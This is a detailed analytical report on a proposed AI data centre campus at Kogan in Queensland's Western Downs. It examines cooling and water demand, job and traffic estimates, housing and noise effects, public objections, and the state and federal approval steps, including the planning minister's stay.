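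### From the chip to the open air

A hall with 360 MW of computers has to get rid of about 360 MW of heat for as long as they run at full load. If the cooling failed, a 1 GW data centre would overheat within minutes, according to The Conversation. w.media reports that Zerra DC's application relies mainly on air-cooled equipment and closed loops. Such a system normally works like this:

1. Liquid, mostly water with additives against rust and algae, flows through metal plates pressed against the hottest chips. Fans cool the remaining parts with air.
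2. Pumps carry the warmed liquid out of the hall.
3. Outside, the liquid passes through finned coils, like those in a car radiator, while large fans blow air across them.
4. The cooled liquid returns to the chips. On hot days, refrigeration machines called chillers cool it further.

The outdoor equipment takes up a lot of room. For AirTrunk's planned 1.2 GW campus on Mamre Road in western Sydney, The Conversation reports 936 large air conditioners, while Information Age's *Concern over Australia's most power-hungry data centre* gives 728 cooling units. Scaled by power capacity, one hall at Kogan would need between 220 and 280.

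Many older data centres use evaporative towers instead. Warm water trickles through moving air, and part of it evaporates, carrying heat away. The operator has to replace the lost water. A litre of evaporating water removes about 0.68 kWh of heat, so one full hall at Kogan cooled this way would evaporate nearly 13 megalitres (ML, a million litres) a day, or about five Olympic swimming pools. GHD's *Water considerations for data centre development* explains that how a data centre releases heat largely determines how much water it needs.

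Pursuit's *What AI data centres really mean for Australia's water supply* reports that developers have asked Sydney's water utility for connections of up to 40 ML a day for a single site, but stresses that this is a worst case. Four halls with cooling towers at Kogan could exceed that. They would evaporate about 19,000 ML a year, nearly 8% of the 244,000 ML that Western Downs Regional Council's *New Bulk Water Source* gives as the most the region's water entitlements actually yield. The region has no unallocated river water, so a campus cooled this way would have had little chance of going ahead.

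### The price in electricity

Unlike an evaporative tower, a dry cooler cannot bring the liquid below the temperature of the air around it. On a dry 38°C afternoon, a tower might cool water to about 25°C, whereas a dry cooler would return it at over 40°C. Some recent AI chips tolerate liquid that warm, but the air-cooled parts of a server need more cooling, so the chillers have to run.

If a chiller uses 1 MW of electricity to move 4 MW of heat, moving all of a hall's heat with chillers would take 90 MW. On a cool night, the fans and pumps might need only 10 or 20 MW. The extra demand would come when households were also running air conditioners. w.media's *Western Sydney councils warn data centre boom is outpacing planning* quotes a council that raised the same concern about data centres in its area, where temperatures have reached 48.9°C.

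Sealed cooling loops can increase electricity use. e-mc2.gr's *Thirsty work* reports that CDC, an Australian operator that also fills its loops once and seals them, uses 1.38 units of electricity for every unit that reaches its computers, and 0.01 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. The extra 38% includes electrical losses and lighting as well as cooling.

Saving water at Kogan could increase water use at power stations, a point Pursuit makes about "waterless" sites in general. A coal station with cooling towers evaporates roughly 1.5 to 2 litres per kilowatt-hour. If such stations supplied all of one hall's electricity, they would use 5,000 to 6,000 ML a year, hundreds of times what the hall would use on site. The real figure should be much lower because the Kogan Creek coal station is air-cooled, the Braemar gas turbines need little water, and wind and solar farms need almost none.

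Operators can reduce the strain on dry coolers on hot days by spraying them with water, and it is not entirely clear whether Zerra DC might do so. Zerra DC's website advertises "100 per cent air-cooled technology", according to Craze, but the planning documents use the word "primarily". Exame later reported that the campus would not use evaporative cooling. Even a little evaporative cooling would add substantially to the campus's small stated water use. Removing a tenth of one hall's heat this way for just 100 hours would take about 5.3 ML, almost as much as the hall is supposed to use in a year. A planning condition that banned evaporative cooling, or capped each hall's yearly water use, would settle the question.

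### What the water figures cover

According to the application, one completed building would need about 16.5 kilolitres (kL, a thousand litres) of water a day to operate, including 5.9 kL that need not be drinkable. w.media and Real Estate Source both report the total for a single building. Craze and techAU report it for the whole campus, which understates the project's water use by a factor of four.

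| | One building | Four buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Running use, daily figure in the application | 16.5 kL a day (6.0 ML a year) | 66 kL a day (24.1 ML a year) |
| Running use, yearly figure in the application | 4.8 ML a year | 19.2 ML a year |
| Running use, developer's later figure | about 21 kL a day (7.7 ML a year) | about 84 kL a day (31 ML a year) |
| Flushing and filling the loop, once | 26.9 ML | 107.6 ML |

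The first two rows should agree, but 16.5 kL a day comes to 6.0 ML a year, and w.media reports 4.8 ML without explaining the difference. The consultants may have treated 16.5 kL as use on a busy day and assumed that average use would be 80% of it, or they may have counted the drinkable water on about 250 working days and the rest on all 365. Either method gives 4.8 ML. The gap is about 5 ML a year for the whole campus, too little to change any conclusion about supply.

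Exame reports that the developer's later figure is 21 kL a day for the first building and may change as the design advances. This is 27% higher than the application's figure, and Exame gives no reason for the increase.

Most of this water seems to be for people. If the campus employed 1,400 staff, as the application estimates, each building would have about 350, and 16.5 kL a day would give each person 47 litres. That is a normal amount for toilets, taps and kitchens, and it leaves very little for topping up the loop.

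AirTrunk's forecast for Mamre Road is similar, at 22.4 ML a year for 1.2 GW, or about 19 ML per gigawatt, according to Information Age. Kogan's four buildings would use 17 to 21 ML per gigawatt. But both figures are developers' forecasts. At the rate CDC reports for its operating data centres, a full hall at Kogan would use 86 kL a day, five times the application's figure. CDC's rate is only a rough guide because it is a rounded average across different buildings, but it suggests that Zerra DC's estimate is on the low side.

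### Rain, a dam and tankers

The nearest town water pipe is about 15 km from the site. Craze reports that Zerra DC would rely first on rainwater, supplemented by on-site recycling and an existing dam. techAU also lists treated wastewater and tankers.

Rain could supply most of a hall's water once the hall is running. Kogan gets roughly 600 mm in an ordinary year. If Zerra DC caught 80% of the rain falling on the roof above a hall's 36,000 square metres of data floor, it would collect about 17 ML, nearly three times the hall's stated use. In a severe drought year with only 200 mm, it would collect 5.8 ML. That is almost enough to meet the application's figure but a quarter short of the later one, and other roofs on the site could make up the difference. To last four months without rain, each hall would need 2 to 2.5 ML of storage, about one Olympic pool, which is modest for a building that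 costs billions. Zerra DC would also have to treat any rainwater used for drinking.

Filling the 26.9 ML loop would take more than a year and a half of ordinary rain from that roof, and the builders need the water before the hall opens. The dam is the obvious source. A landowner's letter of June 2025, published by the Queensland Department of State Development, Infrastructure and Planning as *Objection to Assessment Application for a Regional Interests Development Approval* (2025), describes a feedlot at Kogan East with a 340 ML dam, which holds enough water when full to fill all four loops three times. The department removed the names, but the feedlot's location beside the Braemar power stations and the plan for 24,000 cattle both match the Wambo block.

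Part of that dam's water has come from the gas industry, and the rest from rain runoff. Gas companies pump water out of coal seams to release the gas, and in 2010 Arrow Energy formally agreed to supply the feedlot with between 200 and 547.5 ML of this water a year. By June 2025 the landowner was in dispute with Arrow over the supply and damage to the feedlot's bore. The outcome matters in a drought, when there is little runoff but gas wells still produce water. Zerra DC would also need the right to take over the agreement, and treatment equipment if the water arrived untreated. The Braemar stations already treat such water in their own plants.

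Builders flush new pipes to remove metal particles and dirt, so part of the 26.9 ML would become wastewater that needs disposal. The site is far from any town, and press accounts of the application do not cover where the wastewater would go.

### Compared with the cattle

In the same letter, the landowner wrote that 200 ML of water a year was enough for more than 8,000 cattle, which means at most 25 kL per animal. At that rate, a full herd would need up to 385 ML a year at the feedlot's capacity at the time of 15,400 cattle, and up to 600 ML at its planned capacity of 24,000.

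Four finished data halls would need about 24 ML, or 31 ML on the later figure. Even at CDC's rate they would need 126 ML, a third of what the smaller herd drinks. Replacing the cattle with computers would therefore greatly reduce water use on this block. The region might save much less, because the owners would probably fatten the cattle at another feedlot, where the animals would drink just as much.

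### The construction years

Builders would need up to 322 kL of water a day at the peak, and perhaps another 200 kL a day for dust suppression and other work. The total of 522 kL a day is eight times what the four finished halls would use. A full year at that rate would take 190 ML, about half of what the 15,400-head herd needs in a year. The construction programme runs for four to six years, but water use would be below the peak for much of that time. If the feedlot stayed open during the first stage, the cattle and the builders would need water at the same time.

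Much of the construction water would probably have to be drinkable. For the 1,500 workers in the planned village, 322 kL a day is 215 litres each, about what people use at home. Dam water could keep the dust down with little treatment, but showers and kitchens need a cleaner supply, and at first there would be no hall roofs to collect rain. Zerra DC could build a plant to treat the dam water, or it would have to rely heavily on tankers. At 30 kL a load, supplying 522 kL a day would take more than 17 deliveries, and filling one loop would take about 900.

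If the tankers filled up from Dalby's supply, the campus would still be using town water. Western Downs Regional Council describes groundwater as limited and costly, and some of its smaller communities cannot grow without a new water source. The state gave the council A$4.17 million this year for water infrastructure in Dalby, Craze reports, but that money was not for Kogan.

The council in neighbouring Toowoomba voted in August to draft a ban on using drinking water to operate data centres connected to its network, according to w.media's *Queensland council moves to protect drinking water as data centre enquiries mount* (2026). Such a ban would not address the problem at Kogan, where water use is heaviest before operation begins and the site has no water connection.

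### What the objectors fear

Liza Balmain, a farmer and spokeswoman for Save our Darling Downs, asked in September exactly where the water would come from. She told the news agency AAP, in a report The Queenslander published, that five good seasons had made people complacent just as an El Niño, the Pacific warming that often brings drought to eastern Australia, was taking hold. Zerra DC had already said in its planning documents that a mainly air-cooled campus would not compete with the community for water, The Straits Times reported.

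That answer is convincing for the finished halls. Their water use would be about 0.01% of the region's yield, and a bad drought would require bigger tanks rather than river water. techAU is right to call fears about their cooling overblown. But air cooling doesn't reduce the water needed for a workers' village or a concrete plant, so Balmain's question remains unanswered for the years of construction.

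The developer has since become less dismissive. In a November filing quoted by Kaye, its representatives accepted that many public submissions raised "reasonable matters" about water and other subjects. A spokesperson promised wider consultation and said the company would present changes, according to Mediafax. The state also cited water security when it stopped the council's decision. Angela Prenzler of Western Downs Says Pause, another local group, complained in The Queenslander that no level of government had a law written for projects like this one. The planned national water standards might fill that gap, but they are not yet in force.

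Balmain also pointed out that a larger population would need water, and this may be the bigger long-term demand. If half of the 1,400 permanent staff moved to the district in households averaging 2.5 people, the newcomers would use about 350 kL a day, at 200 litres per person. That is more than five times the stated use of the four halls, and nearly all of it would come from town supplies.

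## Jobs, local effects and public objections

The number of newcomers the district would have to house depends on how many people the campus employs. Urbis, the consultancy that prepared Zerra DC's economic assessment, expects 1,400 permanent jobs on the site. Developers of other large data centres plan far fewer jobs relative to size, and the traffic forecast in the same application is consistent with only a few hundred. Nearly everyone who wrote to the council opposed the project or wanted a delay, but only about a third of them lived within 200 km.

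### How Urbis counted the jobs

According to w.media, Urbis estimates that construction would create about 1,500 direct jobs and 2,120 indirect ones. The finished campus would support another 2,100 jobs beyond the 1,400 on site and add about A$760 million a year to Queensland's economy.

Consultants usually start such an assessment from the developer's own plans. Urbis, for example, took the construction period of four to six years from the project team. Consultants then apply multipliers from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. If a builder orders A$10 million of concrete, they use the tables to estimate how many drivers and quarry workers such an order typically requires, and count those as indirect jobs. Urbis's figures work out to about 1.4 indirect jobs for each construction job and 1.5 for each permanent one.

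Estimates of how many indirect jobs each direct job creates vary a great deal with the method, and they are harder to check than the number of direct jobs. In 2020 the engineering firm Aurecon predicted that a 400 MW solar farm in the same region, the Western Downs Green Power Hub, would create 337 on-site construction jobs and 2,340 indirect jobs, or about seven for each job on site.

Input-output calculations also normally assume that spare workers are available. That is doubtful in the Western Downs, where Western Downs Regional Council's *Western Downs Futures* describes a council scheme for filling persistent vacancies. If an electrician leaves a workshop in Dalby for the campus, the assessment counts a new job, but the workshop has lost a worker. Training could help, though a course the council ran with local partners in the Tara area produced only ten graduates in January 2024.

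The A$760 million is "gross value added", roughly the wages and profits a business generates after paying its suppliers. It comes to about A$217,000 for each of the 3,500 direct and indirect jobs, not far above the Australian average. Urbis may have multiplied its job numbers by typical output per worker. If so, any error in the job numbers would cause a proportional error in the A$760 million. The figure seems to leave out most of the rent, since four halls would earn about A$4.7 billion a year at the Kentucky rate. But much of that rent would go to lenders and to owners outside Queensland, so including it would not help much in measuring local incomes.

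The construction estimate has a similar limit. Spending A$14.5 billion over five years with 1,500 workers works out to almost A$2 million per worker per year. Wages would account for only a small part of that, so most of the money would have to go on materials and equipment, much of it from overseas.

### Would 1,400 people work there?

The mayor, Andrew Smith, gave a lower number in September. He told AAP that the council was hearing of "1000 jobs or more, permanently", and that construction alone could bring more than 2,000, The Queenslander reported. He called that "massive, for our region", but said the council could not decide the application based on the number of jobs.

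For comparison, AirTrunk expects about 500 operational jobs at its 1.2 GW Mamre Road campus in Sydney, according to Information Age. CDC expects 265 at its A$3.1 billion Marsden Park campus, also in Sydney, which has a planned capacity of about 500 MW, according to the NSW Government's *Southern Hemisphere’s biggest data centre gets the green light*. In the United States, the city of Menomonie, Wisconsin, said a proposed US$1.6 billion data centre would have 50 to 75 full-time employees and 200 to 300 contract workers, including guards and landscapers, according to Fox Business' *Mystery company's $1.6B data center proposed for Wisconsin farmland draws residents' ire*.

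The table scales each forecast to Kogan, by power and by construction cost.

| Project | Source | Permanent jobs | Scaled to 1,440 MW | Scaled to A$14.5bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kogan | w.media | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Mamre Road, Sydney | Information Age | 500 | 600 | up to 1,450 |
| Marsden Park, Sydney | NSW Government | 265 | 760 | 1,240 |
| Menomonie, Wisconsin | Fox Business | 250–375 | not known | 1,640–2,460 |

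Urbis's figure of 1,400 jobs looks ordinary for the project's cost, but it is about twice what the Sydney projects suggest for its power capacity. Power seems the better guide, because technicians look after servers, pumps and generators, and a more expensive building does not by itself create more of that work. The figure is also very close to one job per megawatt, so it may come from a rule of thumb.

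These are all forecasts. Microsoft (2025) reports that its three operating Australian data centres actually employ about 200 people in total, an average of 67 each, though they are probably much smaller than the Kogan campus.

The transport assessment in Zerra DC's application forecasts 86 light-vehicle and four bus movements a day at the completed campus. Each movement is a one-way trip, so 43 cars and two buses would arrive and leave each day. Even with two people in every car and 50 on every bus, they would carry fewer than 200 people. Staff who work around the clock in shifts are not all there on the same day, so the total workforce could be twice as large, but still under 400. The application's water estimate, however, would be enough for 1,400 people. One of the two consultants has probably used the wrong number of staff.

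An estimate of 400 to 800 permanent jobs looks better supported than 1,400, and contractors would hold most of them if Menomonie is typical. The first hall might employ 100 to 200 people. Even that many jobs would matter in a small district, especially if the work is as skilled and long-term as the companies promise.

### Trucks, noise and housing

The transport assessment forecasts about 230 heavy-vehicle and 200 light-vehicle movements a day at the peak of construction. Over a 12-hour day, a truck would pass about every three minutes. Some would carry oversized loads such as transformers, cranes and prefabricated building parts. The main access is from the Dalby–Kogan Road. The trucks would do nearly all the damage to roads, because wear rises with roughly the fourth power of axle weight.

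Zerra DC could bring some bulk materials by rail to a private siding in Dalby. This would take trucks off the highways east of the town, but trucks would still have to carry the materials the last 35 km to the site. Once the campus is complete, heavy vehicle traffic would fall to about 30 movements a day.

The forecast for cars is low because most builders would live on the site. Their village would have room for 1,500 people, more than four times Kogan's population of 355. The project is also estimated to create 1,500 direct construction jobs, so the planners seem to expect most of the workforce to come from elsewhere. The village would protect local renters, but workers who eat and relax there would have less reason to spend money in town. If the mayor's figure of more than 2,000 builders is right, at least 500 of them would have to live elsewhere.

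Permanent staff would put more lasting pressure on housing. If half of 1,400 employees moved to the district, they would need about 700 homes, a large number for Dalby, a town of about 13,000 people. Half of 400 employees would need about 200 homes. Rents in nearby Chinchilla rose steeply while gas companies were building there in the early 2010s, then collapsed when the builders left. Western Downs Regional Council now has a housing working group and a local housing plan.

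Western Downs Regional Council's *Major Developments in the Western Downs* recognises that large construction projects have cumulative impacts. At Kogan, for example, CS Energy plans to build its gas-fired Brigalow plant near the digital park, and the two projects could need the same roads and electricians at the same time.

Most of the permanent noise would come from the dry coolers' many fans, which would run day and night. They would spin fastest on hot afternoons but be easiest to hear after dark, when the countryside is quiet. Doubling the number of identical machines adds about 3 decibels, so four halls would be about 6 decibels louder than one. Sound drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a neighbour would have to live twice as far from four halls as from one to hear the same level. Backup generators are louder but normally run only for tests and power failures.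 Near Mamre Road, a Catholic diocese asked AirTrunk to test its generators outside school hours.

The location should help Zerra DC with objections to noise. The site is in the Kogan East Special Industry Area, which planners set aside for heavy industry that needs distance from homes, and there are gas-fired power stations nearby. The people most exposed to the noise may be the builders, who would live beside the first hall while building the later ones. The council could also require noise measurements after opening. Microsoft's *Kemps Creek datacenter project overview* describes an independent report that checked noise from the air handling units and emergency generators at a completed building in Sydney against the planning conditions.

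Craze reported that Zerra DC's plans show the campus replacing the Wambo feedlot. Whiteman (2026) reported in *Anthropic taps a deep well of distrust as it eyes its Australian AI debut* that about 16,000 cattle were feeding there in October. Feedlots commonly need about one worker for every 1,000 cattle, so closing this one might directly eliminate fewer than 20 jobs. Its suppliers could lose more, because a herd of that size eats roughly 50,000 tonnes of grain a year, and nearby farmers would have to sell theirs elsewhere. Neighbours would no longer have the feedlot's smell and cattle trucks.

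### What the submissions show

On 20 November Kaye reported the first count of the public submissions, from a filing for Zerra DC. EconoTimes' *Queensland Data Center Plan Draws 595 Objections or Delay Requests* (2026) gives the total as 598, with two in support, one neutral and 595 objecting or asking for a delay. A week later Howland put the total at 627, with 625 objecting or seeking delays. The later count may include submissions the council was slow to process, and someone may have reclassified the neutral one. In both counts, more than 99% of submissions objected or asked for a delay.

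That share includes both people who want the council to refuse the campus and people who might accept it once the developers have cleared certain environmental hurdles, because neither count separates the two groups.

Five objections arrived in the month before Anthropic's name became public in mid-September. The other 590 in the first count arrived in the eight weeks before submissions closed on 11 November. Anthropic's name probably explains part of the increase, but the premier also announced the project in parliament the week Anthropic was named, which put it in the national news. Few people may have known in August that they could object, because Queensland councils normally invite submissions through a formal notice some weeks after an application arrives.

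About a third of the submissions, or 200, came from people living within 200 km of the site, so Kaye's headline was only partly right to call the opponents residents. A circle of that radius covers about 126,000 square kilometres, almost the area of England, and includes the city of Toowoomba, so the number from Kogan or Dalby could be much smaller. The other 400 or so came from people farther away, who may have good reasons to care about power prices or emissions but will not have to deal with the truck traffic.

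The submissions to the council cannot show what most people in the Western Downs think, because the people who write in are not a random sample. Someone who mildly welcomes a data centre rarely makes a submission. A representative survey of the district would measure local opinion better than more submissions would.

The submissions show unusually strong opposition. The NSW Planning Portal lists 79 submissions on AirTrunk's Mamre Road campus, which is similar in size and has schools and a retirement village nearby. Kogan drew more than seven times as many. It also drew only two letters of support, which suggests that few local businesses believed in the 3,500 jobs, since those that did had good reason to write.

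The petition is also a weak measure of local opinion. It gathered almost 25,000 signatures between August and the end of November, according to The Queenslander, or about 70 for every resident of Kogan. The whole Western Downs has only about 35,000 people, so many of the signatures must have come from outside. *Stop the clyde north data center development*, a petition in Victoria, reported 197,000 signatures against AI data centres across the country.

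### The campaigners, the mayor and the companies

Western Downs Says Pause, the local group that welcomed the state's intervention, is asking for more time. Its point about the lack of specific legislation is strong, because the council has to judge a project larger than any the district has seen using general planning rules and reports that the developer paid for. The gap between the job and traffic figures shows why those reports need independent checking.

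Liza Balmain of Save our Darling Downs distrusts the authorities as well as the developer. In September she said the case for the campus was "all being based on assurances from the premier and the council". Her doubts predate the data centre, and in 2023 she and another farmer asked the same council to support a moratorium on new coal seam gas approvals. Queensland Country Life's *Cecil Plains farmers hoping for Western Downs CSG moratorium* reported that they had five minutes and took no questions, whereas Toowoomba's council had given them 45 minutes and a discussion. Lock the Gate, a national alliance against coal and gas projects on farmland, fought some of its first campaigns in this district, around Tara. The campus was always likely to revive the dispute over gas because it might run on nearby supplies.

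Farmers disagree about AI. Beef Central notes that they already use it for precision spraying, robotics and livestock monitoring, but that AI's demands on water, land and energy are hard to ignore.

Greenpeace Australia Pacific wants governments to halt the approval and construction of AI data centres in Australia until safeguards are in place. Joe Rafalowicz told Howland that the companies were securing water, power and land with minimal input from local communities. The lack of national standards supports the call for safeguards. But a ban on all new approvals would block data centres running on new wind power as well as those running on coal, while the planned federal rules could treat the two differently. His complaint about community input is weaker at Kogan, where hundreds of people made submissions, though many residents may feel that the important decisions had already been made.

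Smith has become more cautious about the project. In September he was excited about what it could do for Dalby, though he stressed that it still needed approval. By December he was saying that the community deserved confidence that "the right questions have been asked". The two positions are compatible, and as mayor he has good reason not to promise an outcome, because his council may have to decide the application.

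Business groups have been friendlier. TSBE, a regional business group, held an evening on data centres at the Dalby racecourse on 5 November, six days before submissions closed. TSBE's *November Enterprise Evening* advertised an update from Zerra DC and a discussion of data centres' role in regional development. Supporters can also cite Deloitte's estimate that a further 3.1 GW of AI capacity would create an average of 14,300 additional jobs across Australia in the period to 2050. That is almost twice as many per gigawatt as Urbis's total, but Deloitte's figure covers the whole national economy, and few of those jobs need be near a data centre.

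Zerra DC and Anthropic's main argument for the project is jobs. In their joint statement of 1 December, they promised people in the Western Downs "skilled, long-term careers for the next generation close to home". Before that, according to Mediafax, a Zerra DC spokesperson had acknowledged that people wanted more say in how the project develops. The company promised changes, but the spokesperson did not specify them.

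Neither company appears to have announced a community fund or a target for local hiring. The developer of the solar farm that Aurecon assessed promised A$100,000 a year to a local fund. At the same rate per megawatt, the contribution for the Kogan campus would be A$360,000 a year, a tiny fraction of the likely rent of more than A$1 billion a year for one hall. Repairing the Dalby–Kogan Road, paying for new housing and training local electricians would probably be worth more to the district, if Zerra DC accepted them as binding commitments.

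### Sydney and Melbourne

Public opposition has affected two other Australian projects. In September, Goodman Group scrapped a Sydney data centre worth about A$1.2 billion after a backlash, Kaye reported. NEXTDC delayed a Melbourne project amid residents' concerns about energy use, and investors sold the company's shares. Campaigners identify the Melbourne project as an expansion in West Footscray. The Guardian's *Under a cloud* found residents of that suburb worried that companies were rushing in "AI factories" with unknown environmental effects.

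The Kogan site has far fewer neighbours than the sites in either city, so noise and the look of the buildings should matter less. But Zerra DC may find it harder than Goodman to abandon its site. Goodman owns many kinds of industrial property and can often put a good site to another use, whereas a cattle block beside a substation is worth much more with a data centre on it. Zerra DC also has a tenant waiting, so it is more likely to offer concessions than to withdraw. This gives the objectors some bargaining power while the application is undecided.

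## Approvals and the 2027 opening date

By early December 2026, Zerra DC had cleared the federal environmental check, one of the four main approvals the Kogan campus needs. The council cannot resume work on the planning application until March 2027, and nobody has announced a decision on foreign investment or an agreement with Powerlink. Even if the other three approvals go well, the first hall is unlikely to open before 2028.

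| Approval | Who decides | Test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development application | Western Downs Regional Council, unless the state takes over | Whether the campus suits the site under the planning scheme, plus any other relevant matter | On hold until 2 March 2027 |
| Federal environmental referral | National Environmental Protection Agency | Whether significant harm to nationally protected matters is likely | Cleared on 25 November |
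| Foreign investment | The federal treasurer, on FIRB's advice | Whether the investment is against the national interest | No decision announced |
| Grid connection | Powerlink | Whether the network can supply the campus safely | No agreement announced |

### What the council has to judge

Zerra DC asked the council in mid-August for permission to change the use of the land. According to w.media, the three proposed uses are "research and technology industry" for the data halls, workforce accommodation, and high-impact industry for the concrete batching plant. The law firm Gadens explains in *Data centre planning approvals in Queensland* that the state has no planning category for data centres, so developers fit them into an existing one. New South Wales has a special state process for data centres above 15 MW.

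The application is subject to impact assessment, the more demanding of Queensland's two procedures. Under the other, code assessment, officials check a plan against written rules and the public has no formal say. Under impact assessment, the developer must advertise the project and the public can make submissions. The council may then weigh any relevant matter, so it could approve or refuse the campus whether or not it met every technical standard.

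Submissions closed on 11 November, and nearly all objected or asked for a delay. Gadens notes that anyone who made a valid submission on time can appeal against an approval in the Planning and Environment Court, without having to show that the project would harm them.

Zerra DC's best planning argument is that the site is in the Kogan East Special Industry Area. A data centre is quieter and cleaner than much of the heavy industry planners intended for the land. But Zerra DC also wants to house up to 1,500 people there during construction, which is an odd use for an area meant to keep people away from industry. The council could approve the data halls but require the housing to go elsewhere.

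In September, techAU listed referrals to state agencies among the outstanding steps. Some of these agencies can only advise the council. Others, legally known as concurrence agencies, can require conditions or a refusal.

Sean reports that the mayor says the council has no deadline. That is roughly true in practice, but Queensland's assessment rules normally allow 35 business days for the decision, and the developer can agree to more. If the time runs out, the developer may treat the lack of a decision as a refusal and go to court. Zerra DC has little reason to do that while it is telling the district that it wants to consult more widely.

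### What the federal decision covers

The federal referral, number EPBC 2026/10667, began on 28 September and ended 58 days later. The agency found that the campus is "not a controlled action", which means only that it is unlikely to significantly harm nationally protected species and places. Cattle yards and cleared paddocks usually offer little habitat for threatened species, so the speed is less surprising than some headlines suggested.

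The finding does not cover greenhouse gas emissions or the adequacy of the power supply. Joe Rafalowicz of Greenpeace called it "frankly absurd" that a project that would use so much energy had passed, Howland reports. The agency could not have refused the campus for using too much coal power, so his complaint is really about the law. For the same reason, Zerra DC cannot cite the decision as evidence that the campus would be good for the climate or the grid.

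The decision also applies only to the four buildings that Zerra DC described. Two more halls, or a gas plant on the site, could need another referral.

### Foreign investment and the grid

The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, can block a foreign investment that he considers contrary to the national interest, and FIRB advises him. Long leases usually count as investments in land, so Anthropic needs his approval although it is only a tenant. Zerra DC, a Singaporean company, would probably also need approval for its interest in the site.

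A refusal would be surprising after federal ministers spent months courting Anthropic. Conditions are more likely, for example on security or access to data. These reviews normally take one to a few months and can run alongside the planning process, so this one probably won't determine the opening date.

The grid connection might delay the opening, because someone has to extend the Braemar substation and build the short line after Powerlink signs an agreement. But Bleijie's order applies only to the planning application, so Zerra DC can keep negotiating with Powerlink during the delay. It can also order equipment if the consortium accepts the risk of not getting permission to install it.

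### Bleijie's direction of 27 November

Jarrod Bleijie, the planning minister, used section 95 of Queensland's Planning Act 2016. Under the Queensland Government's published text, the minister can order a council not to decide an application for a stated period of at least 20 business days. He must give reasons and identify a "state interest", but he need not consult anyone first. *Direction to Chief Executive of the Planning Act 2016* (Bleijie, 2025), an earlier order on three wind farms, relied on "an economic or environmental interest of the State or part of the State", which would cover almost any large project.

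For Kogan, Bleijie cited the potential social, economic and environmental effects of "a complex and significant project", including effects on electricity supply and water security, according to The Queenslander. *Por que esse estado na Austrália disse não* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, also lists concerns about pressure on local infrastructure and the safety of building near transmission lines and other energy plants. The safety concern is awkward for Zerra DC, which chose the site largely because of those lines.

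Bleijie had also called the three wind farms "complex and significant projects" in 2025, so the phrase is weak evidence of his view of data centres. According to the Reuters report in Boursorama, the state has a more practical motive. It wants to finish its own planning framework for data centres before anyone decides this application.

The order stops the whole assessment, including the preparatory work before the councillors' vote. When the stay ends, the assessment resumes where it stopped.

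Several reports understate how long that will take. Stafford's AAP report, *State orders 60-day freeze on huge data centre plans amid community backlash* (2026), left out the word "business" and described a "two-month stay". Sixty calendar days would end on 26 January 2027. But business days exclude weekends and public holidays, as the community legal service LawRight explains in *Time limits*, and the Planning Act also excludes the days between 26 December and 1 January. Counting from Monday 30 November, there are 19 business days before Christmas, 19 in January and 20 in February, and the last two are 1 and 2 March. The stay therefore ends on Tuesday 2 March 2027, 95 calendar days after the order, and the council's process restarts the next day.

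Before then, Bleijie can issue a further direction telling the council to decide by a certain date or requiring particular conditions in any approval. He can also tell it to give a preliminary approval, which accepts a project in principle but does not authorise building. The Act sets no maximum length for a stay, and section 95 does not expressly rule out a second one.

### How a call-in would work

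Howland (2026) reported in *State tells council to pause development decision on Western Downs Digital Park* that the state was considering a call-in. That may be right, but the order is weak evidence for it, because the Act requires every such direction to mention that the minister may call the application in, whether or not he expects to.

To use the power, Bleijie would first have to notify the council, the developer, the referral agencies and every submitter he knows of, and ask for their views, which means writing to about 600 people. He would have to consider the replies before issuing the call-in notice. He cannot call the application in after the stay ends, so the first letters, which would be the clearest public sign of what he intends, would probably have to go out by early February.

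After a call-in, Bleijie could assess the campus himself or ask the council to assess it and then make the decision. Many of the ordinary assessment rules would no longer bind the decision-maker. The submitters would also lose their right to appeal on the merits. They could still seek judicial review, but the court would consider only whether the minister had acted lawfully and fairly.

A call-in that favours the project could therefore be the fastest route to construction, because it would stop several hundred potential appellants from appealing. Western Downs Says Pause, which welcomed the stay, may have gained three months but put its members' right of appeal at risk.

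Letting the stay expire would also help Zerra DC, because a later council approval would be safer from a call-in than if there had been no stay. A minister can normally call in a project even after a council has approved it. Bleijie's *Decision notice* records that he called in the Moonlight Range wind farm on 8 April 2025. He cancelled its existing approval. If he takes no further step on the Kogan application by 2 March, he loses the power to call it in, even after a council approval.

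### Queensland's coming rules

Queensland is finishing a framework that would give the state, rather than local councils, control of data centre approvals. Developers would have to address issues such as local support, Reuters reported. New York took a blunter approach in July and suspended environmental permits for new large data centres, according to Exame.

Bleijie has described his aims but has not published the tests. He wants data centres that are not in "people's backyards", that "help lower power prices" and that protect water and "data sovereignty". Kogan should meet the first aim, and its finished halls would use little water. Lowering power prices would be much harder, and a strict price test could force Zerra DC to sign generation contracts before it gets a permit.

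Crisafulli's talk of streamlined approvals looks doubtful here too. In June his government introduced a bill to create "State strategic projects", a fast track for developments of special importance. On 25 August Gadens saw nothing in the bill that excluded data centres. Parliament then passed it with an amendment excluding them, according to Mondaq's *Amendments To Facilitate Project Delivery In Queensland* and Gadens' *Queensland passes landmark critical minerals and state strategic projects legislation*. The government said it needed time to develop planning rules for data centres. About three weeks later, the premier announced the Anthropic lease in parliament.

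The state may not need another act of parliament for its framework. Since 2025, the Planning Act has let the government require by regulation a social impact assessment for any kind of development that could affect a local community. The developer must study matters such as housing, health services and livelihoods, and usually has to sign a community benefit agreement with the council. It isn't certain that Queensland will use this part of the Act for data centres, but Reuters's mention of local support fits it well.

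For Kogan, the most important clause may be the one on pending applications. Under the Act, such a regulation can leave them under the old rules, pause them until the developer supplies the study and the agreement, or treat them as if the council had never properly accepted them, so that the developer has to apply again. The first option would not delay Zerra DC, but the last could delay it by more than a year.

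### Lessons from wind farms and batteries

Queensland has already used the harshest option for large batteries. On 12 December 2025 it extended the social impact rules to batteries of 50 MW or more and made the state responsible for assessing them. According to Mondaq's *Queensland Plugs Big Batteries Into The Community Benefit And Social Impact Framework*, undecided applications for these batteries lost their status that day, and developers had to meet the new requirements before reapplying.

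Two Cubico wind and battery projects in the Western Downs had a similar experience. Bleijie called in the 700 MW Marmadua Energy Park and the 1.32 GW Middle Creek Energy Hub in June 2025. He asked about community benefit agreements under rules the state had revealed only in May, months after Cubico applied. A year later, Renew Economy's *Signs of life for wind and battery projects* found that Cubico had just finished its social impact assessments, was negotiating with the council, and hoped to submit new applications later in 2026. Marmadua is about 37 km from Dalby, the same distance as the Kogan site.

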